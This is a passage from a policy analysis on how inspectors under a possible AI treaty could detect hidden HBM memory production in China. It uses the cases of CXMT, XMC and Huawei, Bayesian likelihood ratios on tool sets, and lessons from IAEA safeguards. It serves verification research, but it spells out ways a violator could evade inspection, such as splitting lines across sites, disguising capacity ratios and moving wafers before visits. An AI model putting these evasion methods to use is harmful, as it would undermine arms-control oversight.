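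Interposer makers already divide the work at this point when they send wafers with buried vias to Amkor for the reveal. A treaty inspector who looked only for buildings that house every step would therefore miss many innocent interposer lines, which is harmless. But the inspector would also miss an HBM maker that divided the work the same way, and this division would not look unusual.

Splitting the work across sites hides less at the DRAM fab than at the packaging plant. The via-middle order requires the etch and copper fill to be done at the fab, so an inspector there could still find DRAM wafers with filled vias, which have few innocent explanations. The packaging plant's operator can more plausibly claim to be exposing vias for interposers or processors. To test that claim, the inspector would need to see what kind of wafers arrive.

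### A bridge between two fabs

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes how a legal boundary can divide what is physically one plant. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has two fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an enclosed link with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between the buildings without taking them out of clean conditions. Patel and colleagues regard the two buildings as "effectively one fab" in production terms.

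US export law treated two buildings joined by a bridge as separate facilities. One was on a US blacklist and worked on advanced processors. The other building's operator said it made only older kinds of chip, so it could import equipment that the first could not. A wafer from the blacklisted building could cross the bridge, go through an imported machine and return.

The bridge proves only that the buildings can exchange wafers. To argue that they actually do, Patel and colleagues mainly ask whether anyone believes otherwise. Their suspicion is reasonable, since few companies would build an expensive track and leave it idle. An inspector could settle the question with the track's transport logs, which would list any wafers that crossed.

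The December 2024 US rule was meant to close this gap. It added a warning sign, identified as Red Flag 27 in Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, for cases where a customer's plant is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) explains that the supplier must then treat the two buildings as a single facility unless the US government issues an advisory opinion that resolves the concern. Rhodium Group expects suppliers to struggle to give assurances about connected plants in China because they have trouble inspecting them.

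A test based on physical connection still misses plants that stand close together without a bridge. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* gives the example of Pengjin, a start-up that was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a blacklisted, Huawei-linked maker of advanced processors. Pengjin was not on the blacklist and could import most Western equipment. Staff could carry wafers across the street in sealed boxes, or move the machines.

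Companies can also have equipment delivered to a warehouse and decide later where to install it. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), moving a machine from a warehouse to the plant that was always meant to receive it is not a new transfer and needs no new licence. Sending it to a different user would be a transfer, but the government would have to find out about it. For a treaty, the location of each machine after installation matters more than the delivery address.

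A similar cluster has grown up around the DRAM maker CXMT. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that two packaging and testing companies are separated from its Hefei fab by only a street or a wall. One, Xinfeng, gets more than 99 per cent of its revenue from CXMT. That is good evidence that the two companies work closely together, although most of the work may be on ordinary memory. A rule based on ownership would assign a reveal line at Xinfeng to another company, but a rule based on wafers would count it as part of CXMT's module if CXMT's via wafers went through it.

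Patel and colleagues conclude that US policy should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. That makes sense for export decisions, because nobody can be sure where a machine will end up. The same approach would be useless for finding an HBM line. China has DRAM fabs, via etchers, platers and packaging companies, so a boundary around the whole country would always contain the full module.

### Machines sized for the same number of wafers

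A plant can own one machine of each kind without running them as a line. It may have an etcher for sensors, a plater for bumps and a reveal tool for research. The evidence is stronger if the etch, plating and reveal machines can all handle about the same number of wafers a month, because the plant probably intends to run the same wafers through all of them.

When the industry quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity, it assumes that the machines in the sequence have matching throughput, because a single monthly figure is true only if every machine can keep up with it.

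The rough calculation in the table uses figures given earlier: the US threshold of 7 µm a minute for etching, Wei's times for plating, and Mumford and colleagues' estimate for smoothing and reveal. It assumes 30,000 wafers a month, a 30-day month and machines that run 80 per cent of the time.

| Step | Minutes per wafer, 5 × 50 µm vias | Chambers or cells needed | Minutes per wafer, 10 × 100 µm vias | Chambers or cells needed |
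|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep etch | 7 | 7 | 14 | 13 |
| Copper plating | 20 | 18 | 60 | 53 |
| Reveal | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

A matched line therefore has very unequal numbers of machines. Seven etch chambers need 18 plating cells to keep pace with them, so an inspector who expected equal numbers would misread the line.

Suppose a sensor company has seven etch chambers but only one plating cell and one reveal chamber. The etch chambers could cut vias in more than 30,000 wafers a month, but the plating cell could fill them in only about 1,700. Most of the etching must be for something else, which supports the company's explanation.

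The ratio of plating cells to reveal chambers can also help distinguish HBM from interposers, which the list of steps cannot do. A line for interposers with vias 100 µm deep needs about six plating cells for every reveal chamber, while a line for vias of 5 by 50 µm needs two. Suppose a company with 18 plating cells and nine reveal chambers said it made interposers with 100 µm vias. It could fill the vias in only about 10,000 wafers a month, so its reveal chambers would be idle two-thirds of the time. The company might have a good reason for the extra chambers, such as exposing vias for other firms, but an inspector should ask what it is.

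This test would not separate HBM from stacked processors or server memory, whose vias can be about the same size. It also depends on the plant's actual recipes. The times come from different suppliers and years, and a plater twice as fast would halve the number of cells needed. The inspector should therefore time the plant's own machines. A new line may look mismatched because some of its machines haven't arrived, and a violator could disguise a matched line by buying a few spare etchers.

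A mismatch in capacity between steps also doesn't make a plant harmless, so checking for matched capacity works better for finding an industrial line than a small secret one. A line with one chamber or cell for each step could still process about 1,700 wafers a month. At the earlier estimate of 16 H100s per wafer, that is enough memory for about 27,000 processors a month if nothing is lost, or nearly 7,000 if three-quarters of the output fails.

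Comparing capacities may be most useful when the steps are done at distant sites. If a DRAM fab can fill vias in 3,000 wafers a month and a distant packaging company has recently installed reveal and bonding machines for about 3,000, that is a reason to check for shipments between them. But the packaging company may serve several customers, and its capacity would then match their combined orders rather than any one fab's.

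### CXMT

China's attempts to make HBM offer a partial test of these ideas. Analysts and reporters have tried to find out who is making it, mostly without access to the plants, and we can see, at least in part, where they got their information.

CXMT's equipment was an early sign that the company could make HBM, but a poor measure of how much it was making. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that CXMT had a large stockpile of tools and predicted that its TSV capacity would match Micron's by the end of the year. Wang and colleagues, writing for the same research firm in June 2026, estimated that CXMT had used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. The first figure is a forecast of capacity and the second is an estimate of actual use, and some via machines may have been idle or not yet installed. An inspector who counted the machines and assumed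 full production would have greatly overestimated CXMT's HBM output.

AI Frontiers cites an analysis which found that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. That is also a judgement about capability. Customs figures are even less specific. Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography machines imported into China rose by more than 200 per cent between early 2022 and early 2024, while the worldwide average for comparable machines from the Dutch maker ASML rose by about 20 per cent. Chinese fabs were evidently buying more advanced machines, but lithography is used to make every kind of chip, and average prices can't show which plant has a TSV line.

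Wang and colleagues compared their volume estimates with CXMT's filings for its stock-market listing, in which ordinary memory made up about 99 per cent of 2025 revenue. That left little room for large HBM sales. The prospectus did not mention HBM, even though CXMT was developing it, so a programme's absence from such a document is poor evidence that it does not exist.

A lack of orders can mislead in the same way. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had not placed orders for mass production of HBM3. Its HBM effort could have stalled, or it could have been changing products. Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was increasingly likely to skip HBM3 and concentrate on the newer HBM3E.

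The news that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities came from a press report, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, which relayed that report on 1 September 2026, described the work as risk production, an early run before a process is fully proven. Two Chinese chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, were testing the memory with their processors and could use it in products in 2027.

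The most detailed account is *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), which relays a Reuters report of 28 October citing two people familiar with the matter. They put CXMT's yield, the share of its output that meets the specification, at 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers, and one of the people expected limited production within two months. In tests, the memory performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E.

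The yield agrees with an earlier estimate. Wang and colleagues had modelled CXMT's eight-high HBM3 with 35 per cent of dies passing on the wafer and 70 per cent of stacks surviving assembly, or about 25 per cent overall. They expected taller stacks to do worse. At 25 per cent, a company has to process 2.8 times as many wafers as it would at 70 per cent to get the same number of good stacks. An inspector who counted CXMT's via machines perfectly but didn't know the yield would therefore overstate its output.

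Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to devote about 30,000 of its roughly 350,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026. The worked example above uses that HBM volume. If the estimate is right and the vias are of the usual size, CXMT should have about seven etch chambers, 18 plating cells and nine reveal chambers, either in Hefei or shared with its packaging partners, which include Tongfu, one of China's large packaging companies. An inspection confined to the DRAM fab might therefore find only the front half of the line.

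### XMC

XMC, also called Wuhan Xinxin, is a subsidiary of YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory. Its plans became public mainly through documents. In March 2024, the Chinese trade press reported a tender in which XMC proposed to develop HBM packaging and to build a line with 16 new machines and a capacity of at least 3,000 wafers a month. That May, Reuters found the same capacity in a corporate database and reported that construction was due to have started in February.

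A tender like this is close to the sign an inspector would want, because it names the product and gives one capacity for a whole line. At the process times used above, 3,000 wafers a month would need only one etch chamber, two plating cells and one reveal chamber, so 16 machines could also cover the remaining steps. But the tender described stacking several whole wafers, so XMC could have meant to bond the wafers first and cut the vias after thinning. The line would then have no reveal step.

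The machines would have been hard to interpret without the purpose stated in the documents. XMC also makes flash memory and image sensors and has experience bonding wafers, which could explain deep etchers, copper platers, bonders and very precise polishers. A government hiding an HBM line would presumably not publish its purpose.

By December 2024, the US government was treating XMC as a serious prospective HBM maker. Rhodium Group lists it, as a YMTC subsidiary developing HBM, among 16 organisations subject to the tightest new restrictions on foreign-made equipment. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that XMC was making HBM wafers for Huawei and that another company, SJSemi, was packaging them, at a scale suited to research rather than high-volume production. They included a satellite picture of XMC's fab. Satellite pictures can show that a building exists and how quickly it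 is growing, but not which machines are inside.

If that account is right, XMC and SJSemi are a real example of a divided HBM line. XMC is in Wuhan and SJSemi is based in Jiangyin, several hundred kilometres to the east, so no shared campus fence or wafer bridge would link them. Trade records might reveal the link, and they have already exposed some of what SJSemi receives. Patel and colleagues note that US authorities penalised the American foundry GlobalFoundries for selling SJSemi more than $17 million of chips without a licence. But shipments from Wuhan would not cross a border, so an inspector would need Chinese domestic records to find them.

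### Huawei's unnamed supplier

Huawei announced its own HBM before anyone outside the company could identify its maker. TrendForce names two types, HiBL 1.0 for the Ascend 950PR AI processor and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. Downing (2026) reported on 25 November in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that Huawei was shipping its own HBM "without a named source", while no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume.

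AI Frontiers suggested in February 2026 that CXMT might make Huawei's memory, or that Huawei might make it with partners. The research group Epoch AI models CXMT and XMC as Huawei's domestic suppliers and assumes that CXMT makes ten times as much HBM as XMC. Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* that CXMT had supplied HBM samples to Huawei. This makes CXMT a plausible supplier, but Huawei could test the samples and still buy from another company.

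Finished products are the firmest evidence so far, although much of it counts against a Chinese HBM line. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the earlier Ascend 910C that found HBM from Samsung and SK hynix. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows memory modules too far from the processor dies for ordinary HBM. Epoch AI concludes that this chip probably uses something closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones, though it allows for a custom design. If the memory is closer to LPDDR, one of the two products that Huawei calls HBM may need no TSVs, and there would be no via line to find.

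For the remaining chip, the 950DT, Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC could together supply enough HBM for about 240,000 units in 2026, and that smuggled HBM could be enough for another 80,000. Both figures come from a model, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

Smuggling makes it risky to infer domestic production from the number of chips sold. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that foreign HBM reaches China through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors, and that Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory. This suggests that Huawei's supply was short, but it doesn't show which plant made the memory Huawei did have.

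Huawei will disclose more at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) reports that Huawei and CXMT are on the programme, along with Samsung and SK hynix. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a Huawei design with data connections twice as dense as those in the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. It is unclear how close the design is to production. A design paper might reveal the number and spacing of the vias, but it need not name a fab.

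### How outsiders found out

The table sorts the evidence in the three cases by type.

| Evidence | CXMT | XMC | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool purchases | A stockpile suggested capability | The tender proposed 16 machines | None that identified a maker |
| Combination of tools at a plant | None reported | A planned line, with no reported inspection | None reported |
| Company documents | Filings suggested low volume | The tender and corporate records revealed the plan | Announcements named the products |
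| Informants | Revealed the yield and timing of HBM3E | No clear role | Revealed a shortage |
| Finished product | Customers tested samples | None reported | A teardown found foreign HBM in an earlier chip |

None of these public accounts depends on someone having found the full TSV module in a plant, but this is only weak evidence against the method. Reporters can't walk through Chinese fabs, and intelligence agencies may know more than they publish. The companies also had reasons to attract attention, since CXMT needed customers to test its memory and XMC needed bidders. A secret programme would reveal less through tenders and samples, so physical inspection would be more valuable.

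Equipment sales figures alone seem unlikely to fill the gap. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of machines for hybrid bonding of individual dies, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, and the total doesn't show who the buyers are or what they make. Foreign suppliers' sales figures also leave out Chinese-made machines, and Tom's Hardware names Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason as developers of tools for assembling HBM.

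The finished product could be a better starting point for an inspector, who could cut open the memory in a 950DT, measure the vias and photograph the die layout. If the layout matched the lithography masks at CXMT or XMC, the inspector would know where the wafers came from. Shipping records and process logs from that fab could then lead the inspector to the plant that exposed the vias, even if it belonged to another company in another city.

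## Calculating what the full sequence adds

How much the full TSV module should raise an inspector's suspicion depends on how many HBM sites have it and how many other sites do. Nobody has published these counts, but the arithmetic still shows which counts matter and when checking six steps is hardly better than checking one.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a sign is the share of HBM sites that have it, divided by the share of other sites that have it. A sign found at 80 per cent of HBM sites and 10 per cent of the others has a ratio of 8. A cleanroom has a ratio of 1, because all fabs have cleanrooms.

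Bayes' rule gives the effect of a sign on the odds that a site makes HBM:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

If 5 of 100 candidate sites make HBM, the odds for any one of them are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises those odds to 8 to 19, which is a probability of only about 30 per cent.

For two signs, A and B, the chain rule of probability gives the combined ratio:

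ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × (share of HBM sites with A that also have B ÷ share of other sites with A that also have B)

The bracket contains only what B adds once the inspector has seen A. Salinas and Stanford (2024) show in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* that multiplying the separate ratios for A and B is safe if the two are conditionally independent, meaning that within each group a site with A is no more likely than any other to have B. Otherwise, someone has to count how often the signs occur together.

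Medical data show how large the error from multiplying ratios can be. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten had cancer. The first test was positive for 9 of them and for 129 of the 1,299 others, so the positive rate was 9.1 times as high among patients with cancer. The second was positive for 8 and 111, a ratio of 9.4. Multiplying the two ratios gives 85, which would put the chance of cancer after two positive tests at almost 40 per cent. But 8 patients with cancer and 63 without it tested positive twice, so the true ratio is about 16 and the chance of cancer is 11 per cent.

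Ten cancers are too few for precise figures, but the cause of the gap is clear. Nearly half of the healthy patients with one false alarm had a second, compared with 9 per cent of healthy patients overall. The same problem can also occur with different tests. In *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, a study of a bacterial infection, a model that treated five tests as independent predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did.

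Via tools also tend to be found together, because plants buy them as a set whatever they make. Multiplying the separate likelihood ratios for each tool overstates the evidence whenever the tools cluster more at innocent sites than at HBM sites. That is likely here, because each tool is present at almost every HBM site, which leaves little room for extra clustering.

### When the rarest tool is enough

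If every innocent site with the rarest tool also has all the other tools, the full module adds nothing to the evidence from the rarest tool alone.

1. The share of innocent sites with the full module then equals the share with the rarest tool.
2. Every HBM site with the full module has the rarest tool, so the share of HBM sites with the module can't be larger than the share with the tool.
3. The likelihood ratio of the module divides an equal or smaller number by the same number, so it can't exceed the ratio of the tool.

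The two ratios are equal only if every HBM site with the rarest tool also has the rest of the module. If some don't, requiring the whole module gives a weaker sign than requiring that tool alone.

Real cases will fall short of this limit, but the chain rule still caps how much the other tools can add. If a fraction *s* of the innocent sites with the rarest tool also have all the others, the other tools can multiply the odds by at most 1/*s*. This means they can raise the odds by at most 100 per cent when *s* is one-half and 11 per cent when it is nine-tenths.

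The reveal etcher is the case to test because it is probably the rarest machine in the module. Innocent plants that own one usually have the other tools too, and the main exceptions are packaging companies such as Amkor. If those companies make up a third of the innocent owners, then *s*, the share of innocent owners with the full module, is two-thirds, and finding the other tools multiplies the odds of undeclared stacking by at most 1.5.

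Whether they count as exceptions depends on how the inspector defines a site. Under the rule that treats plants working on the same via wafers as one site, Amkor and the foundry that supplies it together have the full module, and *s* is close to 1. An inspector needs that rule to catch an HBM line split between two cities, but it also removes most of what the other five steps could add to the reveal.

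This assumes that the inspector can tell a reveal etcher from the general-purpose silicon etchers that many sensor makers own. General-purpose etchers aren't rare, so if the inspector knows only that a plant has some kind of silicon etcher, finding the rest of the module adds much more evidence.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The counts in this example are invented to show the method. Of 100 candidate sites, 5 make HBM, and one of those 5 sends its wafers elsewhere for the reveal.

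| Sign | HBM sites with it (of 5) | Other sites with it (of 95) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide deposition | 5 | 90 | 1.06 |
| Deep etcher | 5 | 80 | 1.19 |
| Barrier and seed sputtering | 5 | 76 | 1.25 |
| Copper polisher | 5 | 50 | 1.9 |
| Copper plater | 5 | 38 | 2.5 |
| Reveal etcher | 4 | 12 | 6.3 |
| Full module | 4 | 10 | 7.6 |

An inspector who multiplied the six separate ratios would get 47 and conclude that a site with the full module had a 71 per cent chance of making HBM. Only 4 of the 14 sites with the full module make it, or 29 per cent. The inspector's estimate is too high because multiplying the ratios implies that fewer than two innocent sites have all six tools, when ten do.

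Ten of the 12 innocent sites with a reveal etcher have the whole module, so finding the other five tools multiplies the odds that a site makes HBM by only 1.2, raising the probability from 25 to 29 per cent. The full module adds much more to the evidence from a deep etcher. Among sites with a deep etcher, 4 of the 5 HBM makers and 10 of the 80 others have everything else, so finding the rest of the sequence multiplies the odds by 6.4.

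Suppose the inspector then looks for DRAM wafers and for equipment that bonds tall stacks. All four HBM sites with the module have both, but only one of the ten innocent sites does. Finding both multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the probability to 80 per cent.

Each sign also allows two kinds of error, false alarms (innocent sites that have the sign) and misses (HBM sites that lack it).

| Sign the inspector requires | HBM sites found | False alarms | Misses | Chance that a flagged site makes HBM | Visits per HBM site found |
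|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95 | 0 | 5% | 20 |
| Deep etcher | 5 | 80 | 0 | 6% | 17 |
| Reveal etcher | 4 | 12 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| Full module | 4 | 10 | 1 | 29% | 3.5 |
| Full module, DRAM wafers and stack bonding | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 1.25 |

Requiring more signs can reduce false alarms but cannot reduce misses. Fanshawe and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a rule that requires two positive tests cannot catch more disease than one test alone. The deep etcher is a poor sign of HBM, but in this example neither it nor the four other tools that work on the front of the wafer miss any HBM maker.

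### When a single tool does better

Changing the invented counts can reverse the ranking.

| Change to the example | Single tool (HBM / other sites) | Full module (HBM / other sites) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Reveal etcher: 4 / 12, or 25% | 4 / 10, or 29% |
| Every innocent site with a reveal etcher has the rest | Reveal etcher: 4 / 12, or 25% | 4 / 12, or 25% |
| Reveal etchers are common | Reveal etcher: 4 / 40, or 9% | 4 / 10, or 29% |
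| All five HBM sites do the reveal, but two receive wafers with filled vias | Reveal etcher: 5 / 12, or 29% | 3 / 10, or 23% |
| The inspector looks only at DRAM fabs | Deep etcher: 5 / 2, or 71% | 4 / 2, or 67% |

The single tool is better evidence than the full module when requiring the rest of the module excludes a larger share of the HBM sites than of the innocent ones. The DRAM row assumes that all five HBM makers are DRAM fabs, and that the only other DRAM fabs with deep silicon etchers are two that make stacked server memory with the full module. Under these assumptions, most of the evidence comes from knowing that a plant makes DRAM, and one deep etcher there is better evidence than a complete module at a plant of unknown purpose.

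The number of innocent candidates matters as much as the choice of sign. If the five HBM makers were hidden among 1,000 sites and the innocent ones had the same mix of tools, about 105 innocent sites would have the full module. The probability that a site with the module was an HBM maker would then be under 4 per cent. Even with DRAM wafers and stack bonding, it would be only 28 per cent. An inspectorate that starts from a short list of DRAM makers and their partners therefore learns much more from the same evidence than one that searches every chip plant.

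Misses are harder to estimate because a violator can deliberately avoid detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a verification system's chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance of catching one on the least-guarded route, since a rational violator would take that route. This estimate ignores the route's difficulty and expense for the violator. Even so, the miss rate of one in five is based on companies that arranged their plants for commercial reasons, so it doesn't describe a government that knows what inspectors look for.

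Suppose only one of the five HBM makers keeps the whole module on one site. The probability that a site with the module makes HBM then falls to 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. For a site without the module, the probability rises from 1.2 per cent in the original example to 4 in 89, or 4.5 per cent. The starting point was 5 per cent, so failing to find the module barely lowers the probability that a site makes HBM.

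### How nuclear inspectors grade their evidence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear programmes into weapons programmes, has a formal system for evidence of this kind, called the Physical Model. It is a set of reference volumes on the steps of the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mining onwards. The agency drafted it in the late 1990s, after Iraq had come close to building a bomb in secret facilities. For each process, the volumes list indicators such as equipment and materials, and grade each one as strong, medium or weak.

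Published accounts differ on what the grades mean. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) says that IAEA staff and consultants grade an indicator by how specific it is to one step of the fuel cycle. Versino, El Gebaly and colleagues, who worked with IAEA staff, also describe specificity as the test in *Integrating IAEA's Physical Model with JRC's The Big Table document search tool* (2013), and they mention some indicators that rate "less than weak". But *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis* (Renda, Kim and colleagues) defines a strong indicator as necessary and sufficient for an activity, a medium one as necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one as neither.

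Under Renda and colleagues' definition, a cleanroom is a medium indicator of HBM production because nobody can make HBM without one, even though its likelihood ratio is 1. Specificity is much closer to what the ratio measures. Judged by specificity, a deep etcher would be a weak indicator, a reveal etcher perhaps a medium one, and an order for HBM base dies a strong one.

Reed and Feldman want the agency to add a separate rating for how necessary an indicator is. Their example is the rotor of a uranium centrifuge, which a country can make from either a special steel or carbon fibre, so the lack of one material proves little. The lack of a plasma reveal etcher also proves little, because a plant can expose its vias with wet chemicals instead.

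The agency reads indicators together. For each country, a State Evaluation Group maps what it knows onto the fuel cycle and asks whether the equipment fits the declared activities in kind and in scale. Checking whether the capacities of etchers, platers and reveal tools match would be similar. A watch list can also include common goods. Versino and colleagues describe one for Iraq that kept items exporters had stopped controlling because they had become too widespread. These items could still be useful indicators in particular cases. Copper platers and grinders could appear on a treaty's list for the same reason.

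*Synthesis and evaluation analysis of the physical model indicator information*, by Ruan, Carchon and Liu, proposed combining the grades with fuzzy sets, a mathematical way of handling verbal judgements, because safeguards information may be impossible to quantify. This avoids false precision, but an analyst using either verbal grades or numbers can still count three medium indicators from one purchase as three separate pieces of evidence.

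It is hard to tell how well the system works because the volumes are confidential, so outsiders can't check how often a graded indicator pointed to the right place. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the IAEA's wider record, which is public. Under the agency's standard agreements, inspectors failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker counts four countries where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities, and none of those investigations began mainly with its own routine procedures. Those in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly because of tips from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq the agency was using special powers from the United Nations after the Gulf War.

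This record is not a fair test of graded indicators, because the standard agreements concentrate on declared facilities and some of the failures came before the Physical Model existed. The Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement, gives inspectors access to many more places. Baker finds no known major failure under it, but also hardly any attempts to cheat.

The cases suggest that indicators are better for testing a suspicion than for raising one. Syria told the agency that some suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. A full TSV module could likewise help test a suspicion once a whistleblower or an intelligence service had named a plant. The MIRI draft provides for such tips. It protects whistleblowers, and the United States and China would each run their own intelligence effort alongside the coalition's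 inspectors.

### What to do at each level of probability

Baker describes an efficient approach of first using cheap methods that produce many false alarms to pick out suspects, then using expensive, reliable methods on those few. For HBM, the steps could look like this.

| Chance that the site makes HBM | Typical evidence | What the inspector should do |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | A deep etcher at a plant of unknown purpose | Check declared products, customers and chemical purchases, and add the site to a pool for random visits |
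| 25–30% | The full module | Ask which product needs it, examine wafers on a short-notice visit, and trace any partner plants |
| About 80% | The module, DRAM wafers and stack bonding | Inspect at once, copy the process logs, cut open a stack and compare its layout with the lithography masks |
| Above 95% | The same, plus undeclared HBM base dies or finished stacks | Report a violation |

At a probability of 80 per cent, one flagged site in five is innocent, so the evidence justifies an intrusive inspection but not a penalty. One more good sign would justify a penalty. If HBM base dies were 20 times as common at the HBM makers still under suspicion as at the innocent sites, finding them would raise the odds from 4:1 to 80:1, or almost 99 per cent.

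Inspectors can use these levels to rank sites, but the threshold for a visit should depend on how bad a miss would be. If overlooking an HBM line is as bad as 50 wasted visits, a visit is worthwhile at any probability above about 2 per cent. By that standard, inspectors should visit all 85 sites with a deep etcher and use the full module only to decide where to go first.

A treaty also has to give inspectors the right to visit suspect sites. Koopmanschap and Barten found these visits, called challenge inspections, in six of the eight proposals they compared, but inspections of chip fabs in only three. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections, which they say include interviews, cameras and inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. Refusing an inspection should also count as evidence. In principle the IAEA can report a country just because it can't verify compliance, although Baker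 notes that it tends to wait for clearer signs of a serious violation.

Short notice matters more for wafers than for machines. For nuclear inspections, the Additional Protocol typically gives a country 24 hours' warning. In that time a plant could drive a month's unfinished wafers away in one van, though it could hardly remove a plating line. Uranium particles can stay on surfaces after the material has gone, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Inspectors should therefore ask for the wafer-tracking records as soon as they arrive and compare them with the wafers still in the building.
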